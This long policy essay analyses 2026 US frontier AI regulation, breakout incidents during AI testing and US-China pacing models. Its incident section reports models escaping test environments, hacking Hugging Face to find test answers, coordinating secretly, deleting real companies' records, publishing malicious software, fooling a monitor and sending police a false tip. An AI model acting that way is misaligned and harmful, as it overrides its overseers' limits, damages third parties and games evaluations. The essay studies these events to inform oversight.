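In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Trump was due to sign a broader executive order that month but delayed it over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed it on 2 June.

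The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release. The American Bazaar reported that the White House insisted this created no mandatory licensing, permitting or pre-clearance. Ropes & Gray (2026) agrees that the order is voluntary in form, but considers the classified tests and the review window to be the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

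"Frontier model" therefore has two legal meanings in the United States. The states define it by training compute, while the federal test measures cyber capability against a secret threshold. The federal test measures the danger it targets more directly, but it covers only cyber capability, so being able to help design a pathogen would not bring a model under the federal definition.

Fortune (2026) reported that the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August and does not plan to publish it.

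### The Commerce Department's letter

The government has also used compulsion. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which under export-control law tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without a published rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person access to them. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

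Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Its other models stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity uses. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* analysed it. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

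The legal basis for applying export controls to the use of a model is uncertain. Export-control law usually governs the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how, but a person who types questions into a chatbot never receives the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the extension to use alone unprecedented and reports that it worried developers and their customers. No court had ruled on the question before the withdrawal.

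This episode helps explain why Conner and others call the federal system "de facto" licensing. A company may decline the voluntary review, but it knows that the Commerce Department can cut off foreign users' access to a released model overnight, and in practice everyone's. Most companies would rather satisfy the government beforehand. The label is somewhat too strong, though. The letter did impose a licence requirement, but only on two models from one company for 18 days, and other developers have no general duty to ask permission. Ordinary licensing would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal, whereas here a developer has to guess what would provoke a letter.

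### The six-company accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence"; "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

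The companies promised "robust internal controls", with staff who have enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that an independent external auditor would assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board would read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord has no announced means of enforcement, although its text says that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time".

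The accord adds little to disclosure. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the announced steps requires a company to send their findings to the government or the public. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. In California, however, SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a large developer that falsely claimed to have passed its audit could be fined.

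Congress has not filled the gap. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made an earlier House task force's conclusions obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Amodei has since outlined a much stricter federal law that would require testing and let the government block risky training.

### Objections and replies

Safety-minded critics regard the state laws as paperwork. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom admitted that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including safety and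 accountability, and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely.

Defenders reply that lawmakers have to begin somewhere, and Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later rules without freezing a valuable technology. That is reasonable, but the laws set no minimum level of safety. A company with a weak framework can comply easily, and ambitious promises add legal risk, so every company has a reason to promise less. Illinois's audits should show whether companies do what they say, but they will be less useful for judging whether a company's plans are good enough, because auditors mainly check compliance. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted text does not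 require them.

The complaint that these laws will crush small companies is weaker. According to its findings, SB 53 is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the $500 million threshold exempts them from nearly all the expensive requirements. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but their main duties would be to write a short report on each model and to report incidents. California must also review its definitions every year and, as part of that review, consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

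Open-weight developers can publish their models under all three laws. The security duty in the framework concerns unreleased weights, so it does not prevent a planned release. A developer might well never hear about an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer, but the time limit starts only when it learns of one. Small developers have a stronger objection to the federal review, because a company that has not seen the framework cannot know whether its model is covered. Fortune reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

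State laws are much alike so far, though Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can write one set for both. A company with revenue of $500 million can manage the remaining differences, such as reporting deadlines, by following the strictest rule. Both states may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still want copies of the reports. The patchwork would become a more serious problem if many more states passed laws and each added its own audit.

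The federal government could also undo the state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft bill would create a national framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. If Congress overrode the frontier laws without replacing them, it would remove the country's only binding disclosure duties.

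Some evidence supports the suspicion that the largest companies are writing their own rules. Khan (2026), in an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how OpenAI offered Washington its blueprint just as officials were looking for a federal approach. SB 53 builds on industry practice; according to its findings, the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. In August, the federal framework was available to the companies under review but not to the public.

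The usual defence of a rule based on existing practice is that it stops a company from quietly abandoning that practice when competition gets fierce. SB 53 also states that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient, which a common rule can correct. This defence works for the state laws, which an Attorney General can enforce, but not for the accord, which the companies can abandon without legal consequences. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he doubted the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

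### What an American official could tell Beijing

A federal official describing America's frontier models to a Chinese counterpart in December 2026 could hand over everything the companies have published, including their frameworks, their risk summaries and the accord. This would take no special legal authority, since the documents are already online. From January 2027 the official could add New York's list of large developers, though it would not show which models they have.

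California's confidential files are harder to use. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. The clause does not mention the quarterly summaries on internal use. New York's office will be able to share both incident reports and summaries with "other governmental entities", a phrase the law does not define. Neither state's law provides for passing reports on to a foreign government. A federal official who gave one to China would also be bound by the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal companies' secrets without legal authorisation.

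The federal government's test results might be the most informative material, but they are also the most restricted. The June order promises developers confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026), and the benchmark is classified. The president can authorise the release of classified information to another government, but that alone would not free officials from terms they had agreed with a company. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting American technological advantages from foreign adversaries among the order's aims, and sharing the results would be in tension with that aim. Information from export licences is also confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest.

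An official could still warn Beijing of a breakout through the incident channel, under the president's general authority over foreign relations. But the official might not find out in time, because no federal AI law requires the developer to tell the federal government. The news might come from a company's phone call, a report forwarded by California's government or a press article.

A new executive order could restore the duty to report training runs, but the Defense Production Act powers behind the 2023 order will lapse unless Congress renews them. For now, if a Chinese official asked how many frontier models American companies were training, the American official would have to rely on intelligence, company announcements or whatever the companies chose to say when asked.

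## The 2026 incidents and what a breakout plan would contain

Between July and September 2026, four American developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. The known damage was small, but some developers took months to notice what their models had done, and some victims found out only when the developer told them.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer recognised it | Developer told the victims | Developer told the public |
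|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic cases | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount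 of private data.

The models had a reason to cheat, because the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the models discussed with each other. The models were supposed to work separately, but they had improvised a message board inside a shared software service, where they exchanged discoveries and divided up the work. Some declined to take part. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO".

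OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team had seen the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test run that was using the board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the shared service crashed on 4 July, staff took it offline and rebuilt it. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

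The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July and concerned its internal network. OpenAI's investigators connected it to the break-in a day later.

OpenAI then withdrew the test, cut network access for research work and restricted access to the research model. It now requires automated monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

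### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

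In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

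The fourth case came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and the July search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now keep tests off the internet by default, confirm that each task has a solution and tell the model what it may access.

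In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

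CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems, the first known breakout by a Google model. All four developers are American, but that is weak evidence that American models behave worse, because China does not ask developers about such events for its register.

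Anthropic published more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites and bypassed restrictions on data that sites charged for. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged these cases much less serious than the earlier ones, but cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

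### The parts of a breakout plan

These cases suggest that a breakout plan needs to cover detection, authority to stop the model, tracing, notice to victims and governments, and conditions for resuming.

Detection failed mainly because the developers did not monitor the tests adequately. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts afterwards. A breakout plan should therefore list which training runs, internal tests and outside tests the developer monitors, and how.

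A breakout plan should also avoid relying on one kind of monitor. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. Network records do not depend on a model's account of what it is doing. Outsiders may notice an incident first, as Hugging Face did, so they need a contact at the developer who can act on a report.

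The alert of 27 June shows why the authority to stop a run matters. OpenAI's responders had found the message board but let the run continue. The company now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule will cause some unnecessary interruptions, but an interrupted test does far less harm than a break-in at another company.

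Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It then found another version on 29 July, ten days after the alarm. A government register that covered unreleased versions would give developers a reason to keep a complete list of their models.

Tracing means finding out what the model touched, and it can take a long time. OpenAI found that its models had also used other people's accounts on four outside services. In August, Anthropic needed records from January to find its fourth case, so it would have missed the case under a plan that let it delete test logs after three months. The developer may also misjudge the cause at first. In July, Anthropic called its cases closer to an "operational failure", but in September it blamed the models' behaviour much more. Outside investigators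 can help. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the OpenAI case, and METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's.

Several groups need notice, but at different times. Victims need to know quickly so they can change passwords and look for damage. The makers of any flawed software need time to fix it before the details become public. Governments need enough information to judge whether other organisations are in danger. Anthropic told its three victims within four days of starting its review, although one had not responded by the time Anthropic published. OpenAI's new protocol will specify who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate", but its published outline contains no time limit or mention of governments.

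Developers may be most tempted to neglect the plan's conditions for resuming work. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after opening a security incident. It had fixed the flaws it knew about but had not realized that the models had been communicating. A plan should require the developer to understand what happened, test the repair and get approval from someone who is not responsible for the delayed project before resuming.

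### What developers' frameworks contain

The best-known safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly describe which dangerous capabilities each company looks for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. They help a company decide whether a model is safe enough to release, but give much less guidance on what to do in the hours after a breakout. Anthropic's policy also provides for a risk report every three to six months, which is useful for review but far too infrequent to serve as a warning.

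Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about handling breakouts is in their accounts of the incidents.

| Part of the plan | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitors reasoning when its strongest models use tools in training or tests | Monitors risky tests in real time and reviews most other internal agent use afterwards |
| Stopping | Staff pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Monitor blocks the action and ends the task |
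| Tracing | Improving its security logs | Improving its tools for investigating transcripts |
| Notice | Will name who decides; no time limit | Promises criteria for what it publishes and when |
| Resuming | Will name who approves a restart | Outside testers must first accept its new practices |

If OpenAI put the 30-minute rule in its published framework, California could fine the company for ignoring it. OpenAI could abandon a promise in a blog post much more easily. Moving these commitments into the frameworks would require little engineering work, though the companies' lawyers might object.

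### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe the killer. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

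Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. They called the 81-day delay "unacceptable".

No state law would have required a report. The tip injured nobody and was far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the model had deceived the police rather than its developer. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may not have been trained with enough compute to count as a frontier model. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

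If the laws had covered the tip, the reporting deadlines would have depended on when Anthropic learned of it. Had Anthropic noticed it the same day, the 24-hour limit for emergencies would have expired on 19 July, the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois on 21 July, and California's 15-day limit on 2 August. But if Anthropic first learned of it on 7 October, it would have had until 10 October under New York's rule and 22 October under California's. It published its report on 9 October, so it could have met both deadlines even though the tip had gone unnoticed for 81 days. A duty to monitor the test might have helped the police, but a shorter deadline would not have helped them much.

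The AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced in Congress on 23 July, has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down their most powerful models, but its reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording would probably exclude the Philadelphia tip and might also exclude the Hugging Face break-in, which the bill's sponsors cited as an example of the danger.

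The tip would not have justified a warning to Beijing either, even if the incident channel had existed in July, because it affected one American city's police website and posed no danger abroad. The Mythos 5 package is a better candidate for a warning, because anyone in the world could have downloaded it while it was online. But a warning would have been useful only if sent within about an hour, and Anthropic did not discover the incident until its July review.

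### How much to read into the incidents

Sceptics have good reasons to play these events down. Nearly all the serious cases arose in hacking tests, where the developer had told the model to break into something and had removed safeguards found in customers' versions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and software. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, by Ross McKerchar for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face breach more of a "containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes analysts who doubt that the models are escaping on their own, including one who mocks Anthropic's disclosure as a boast.

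The suspicion of marketing fits the OpenAI case poorly because the victim reported the break-in before anyone knew whose model was behind it. Misconfiguration also explains the case poorly, since OpenAI's models had no open connection and got out through a previously unknown flaw.

It explains Anthropic's four cases better, but still incompletely. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still too often to be reassuring. Anthropic warns that simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

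The detection failures are worrying whatever caused the breakouts. One of Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the company found no attempt by its models to conceal their actions and its investigators could read the models' reasoning afterwards. A more capable model could do far more damage in that time, and one that hid its actions might take even longer to find. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

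The sceptics have a stronger case about released products, whose safeguards would probably have stopped most of these incidents. But developers run their most capable models internally before release, often with fewer safeguards, and a breakout plan that applied only after release would have missed all the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking cases.

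## What happens if only one country regulates

If only one country regulates its AI developers, it risks falling behind the other without becoming much safer. The risk depends on the rule. Registering a model or writing a breakout plan takes developers little time, so either country could require these steps on its own with little risk. Making developers wait months between models would slow them far more, and American companies and politicians spent the second half of 2026 arguing about rules of that kind.

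### The dispute over pacing

The employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wanted Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees,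 companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The four biggest American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Trump answered the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the American edge. Shortly before Xi said at the September summit that AI must always stay under human control, Trump posted that he wanted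 to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, raised a different objection, telling the AI leaders that they set the pace themselves and could agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval system.

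This reply is hard to reconcile with Trump's. If slower American progress lets China catch up, it will do so whether the delay comes from a law or a company's own decision. Sacks's suggestion also requires each company to trust its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had pointed out this problem in July.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in improving itself, and the overall pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government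 could block training or releases. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" because large labs can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups cannot.

Audits and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, but Congress could exempt small companies, as the states did with their $500 million revenue threshold. A harder objection comes from Karpf (2026), who agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition encourages recklessness but does not want the leading company to set everyone's pace. That is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does not settle whether they should wait for China.

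### When safeguards pay without an agreement

An example with illustrative numbers helps show when a country should keep safeguards even if its rival has none. Suppose that the United States and China would each lose 100 points from an AI accident, wherever it began. A national AI programme with safeguards adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an accident, and one without them adds 10. If only one country drops its safeguards, it gains an advantage worth *g* points, and the other loses the same amount.

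If both countries have safeguards, the risk is 4% and each loses 4 points on average. If neither has them, the risk is 20% and each loses 20 points on average. If only one has them, each loses 12 points on average, plus or minus *g*. The table lists the American result first.

| | China has safeguards | China has none |
|---|---|---|
| **US has safeguards** | −4, −4 | −12 − *g*, −12 + *g* |
| **US has none** | −12 + *g*, −12 − *g* | −20, −20 |

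If China has safeguards, the United States gets −4 by keeping its own and −12 + *g* by dropping them. If China has none, the United States gets −12 − *g* with safeguards and −20 without. In both cases, the United States should keep its safeguards as long as *g* is below 8. China faces the same choice.

If *g* is 5, adopting safeguards improves the American result from −7 to −4 when China has them too, and from −20 to −17 when it does not. The United States would prefer China to have safeguards, but it does not need an agreement to justify its own.

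Now suppose *g* is 20. Dropping safeguards gives the United States +8 instead of −4 if China keeps its own, and −20 instead of −32 if China does not. Each side therefore does better by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, but when both drop them, each gets −20 instead of the −4 it would get if both kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever *g* is above 8. An agreement to keep safeguards would leave each side 16 points better off. But a side that cheated undetected would gain another 12, so the agreement would need a good enough chance of catching cheating.

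The threshold is 8 because each country would lose 100 in an accident, and dropping safeguards raises the risk of one by eight percentage points. The country that drops them therefore has an added expected loss of 8. The other country has the same added loss, but a self-interested government ignores that. If each country would lose 1,000 in an accident, the threshold rises to 80. If the loss stays at 100 but safeguards reduce the risk by only one percentage point, the threshold falls to 1.

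Much of the American dispute is about these quantities. Trump says that critics are raising "things that won't happen" and that the winner in AI wins outright, which amounts to a low accident risk and a very high *g*. Amodei thinks both the risk and the value of the lead are high, so he wants domestic rules and coordination with China. If *g* is below the threshold, the model supports Sunstein's view that the United States can sensibly regulate alone.

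The answer also depends on the rule. Registration has a *g* close to zero, but it makes models safer only if someone acts on the information. A breakout plan reduces risk more than registration does, and its *g* is still small. The 60- to 90-day wait might reduce risk a lot, but it has the largest *g* of the three.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

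Each team also has a degree of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind if its rival wins safely, and at *e* = 1, it considers that as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the trailing team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. If a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0, overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will overtake if the first is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most

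*s* = Δ / *e*

up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

In both models, a side takes more risk when it cares more about beating the other. In the 2013 race model, only the winner's AI is dangerous, whereas the payoff table includes accidents from both programmes. A leader in that model also has a reason to want a large lead, which matters for the debate over chip controls.

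In the 2013 model, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for supporters of registration, since an exchange of capability scores between Washington and Beijing might do harm. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements or inspect each other's safeguards, so the result does not count against sharing information on safeguards or incidents.

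### What the payoff table leaves out

The table treats each country as a single player, but much of the pressure to hurry comes from competition within the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would race each other even if China had no AI industry. A US law binding all three could end that part of the dilemma without China's consent.

OpenAI's experience casts doubt on another of the table's assumptions, that the side without safeguards always gains. The company's largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold more than a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. If poor safeguards lead to long interruptions, *g* could even be negative.

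Governments also face this choice repeatedly. Each can respond to the other's conduct when the next model arrives, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than if they chose only once. But if a small lead in AI research grows because AI builds better AI, one round of cheating might be decisive.

The accident figure leaves out some of what each government fears. Anthropic worries about a China that uses the best AI for repression and war, and anyone who considers that outcome catastrophic will put *g* far above 8. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Nobody in the dispute has given a good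 answer, and without one any estimate of *g* is largely a guess.

### How much of the lead a rule would cost

The clearest risk of regulating alone is that the other country catches up. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months. A wait of 60 to 90 days is roughly 29% to 43% of that lag, and two such waits a year could use up most of it.

The real loss would probably be smaller than in this worst case. Amodei's wait would apply to using a new model to develop its successor, so in the meantime a company could presumably sell the model, test it and continue research with older ones. The loss might not be much smaller, though, if the newest model is by far the best at research.

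Anthropic is already trying a milder version. According to VandeHei and Allen, it recently delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, about a fifth of the average lag. It is too early to tell how much this set Anthropic back. The only completed interruption came in June, when a Commerce Department order took two of Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days. In September, Karpf still judged that Anthropic was winning the AI race. But the order affected sales more than research, so it is weak evidence of what a rule that slows development would do. China's filing system is also weak evidence, because it delays public launches but not training.

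Some forms of pacing would have smaller drawbacks. The Noahpinion recommendations, by researchers at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would set a risk threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company that crossed it would move people and computing power from the most dangerous research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. The researchers are not certain that pacing's benefits outweigh its disadvantages, and they warn that rules on American companies alone could put those companies behind Chinese competitors.

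### Developers and customers who go elsewhere

Frontier developers are unlikely to move to China to escape American rules. They would lose access to the best chips, and Huawei, the largest Chinese chipmaker, could not meet their needs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Developers would also have to go through China's filing system before launching a public product. A third country with plenty of American chips would be more attractive, and a US-China agreement would not cover it.

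Customers can move much more easily than developers. Some American companies already use Chinese models, which are often cheaper and open to download. But Anthropic notes that businesses have adopted China's open-weight models less than closed frontier models.

Models built under one country's rules can therefore be used in the other's economy. The low price of Chinese models may matter more to customers than any difference in regulation, but a rule that delayed American models or made them more expensive would also encourage customers to choose Chinese ones.

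Chinese models do seem to have weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government's testing centre found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested alongside it. The danger depends on what the model can do. A model that answers every question about pathogens is harmless if its answers are no better than a library's. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, reports that Anthropic had apparently tested two DeepSeek models and concluded that they posed no national security risk. Chinese models have become much more capable since then.

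Washington could bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Contractors would obey the ban, but a criminal group could still download the models. More American open models would reduce dependence on China, but anyone could strip out their safeguards too. Only the developer can prevent this spillover, by testing a model before releasing its weights and withholding them if it is too dangerous. The United States cannot require that of DeepSeek or Moonshot, so open weights are the best argument for bringing China into an agreement. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, so the problem may shrink even without an agreement.

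### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model can then reach a similar standard without the developer repeating all the research behind the original. Developers often distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

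Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close to the frontier because of large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. According to Willison, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" operations during a dispute over open-weight models in the summer. Anthropic can see suspicious traffic on its own systems, so its claim that copying happens deserves some weight. It is much harder to measure how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

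If Anthropic is right about distillation, it weakens the argument that American restraint gives China the lead. Chinese developers who train partly on the outputs of American models have less to learn from when American developers slow down, so a six-week American delay would delay China somewhat too. Delaying a public release could even widen the American lead, because competitors cannot query a model that is available only inside the company that built it.

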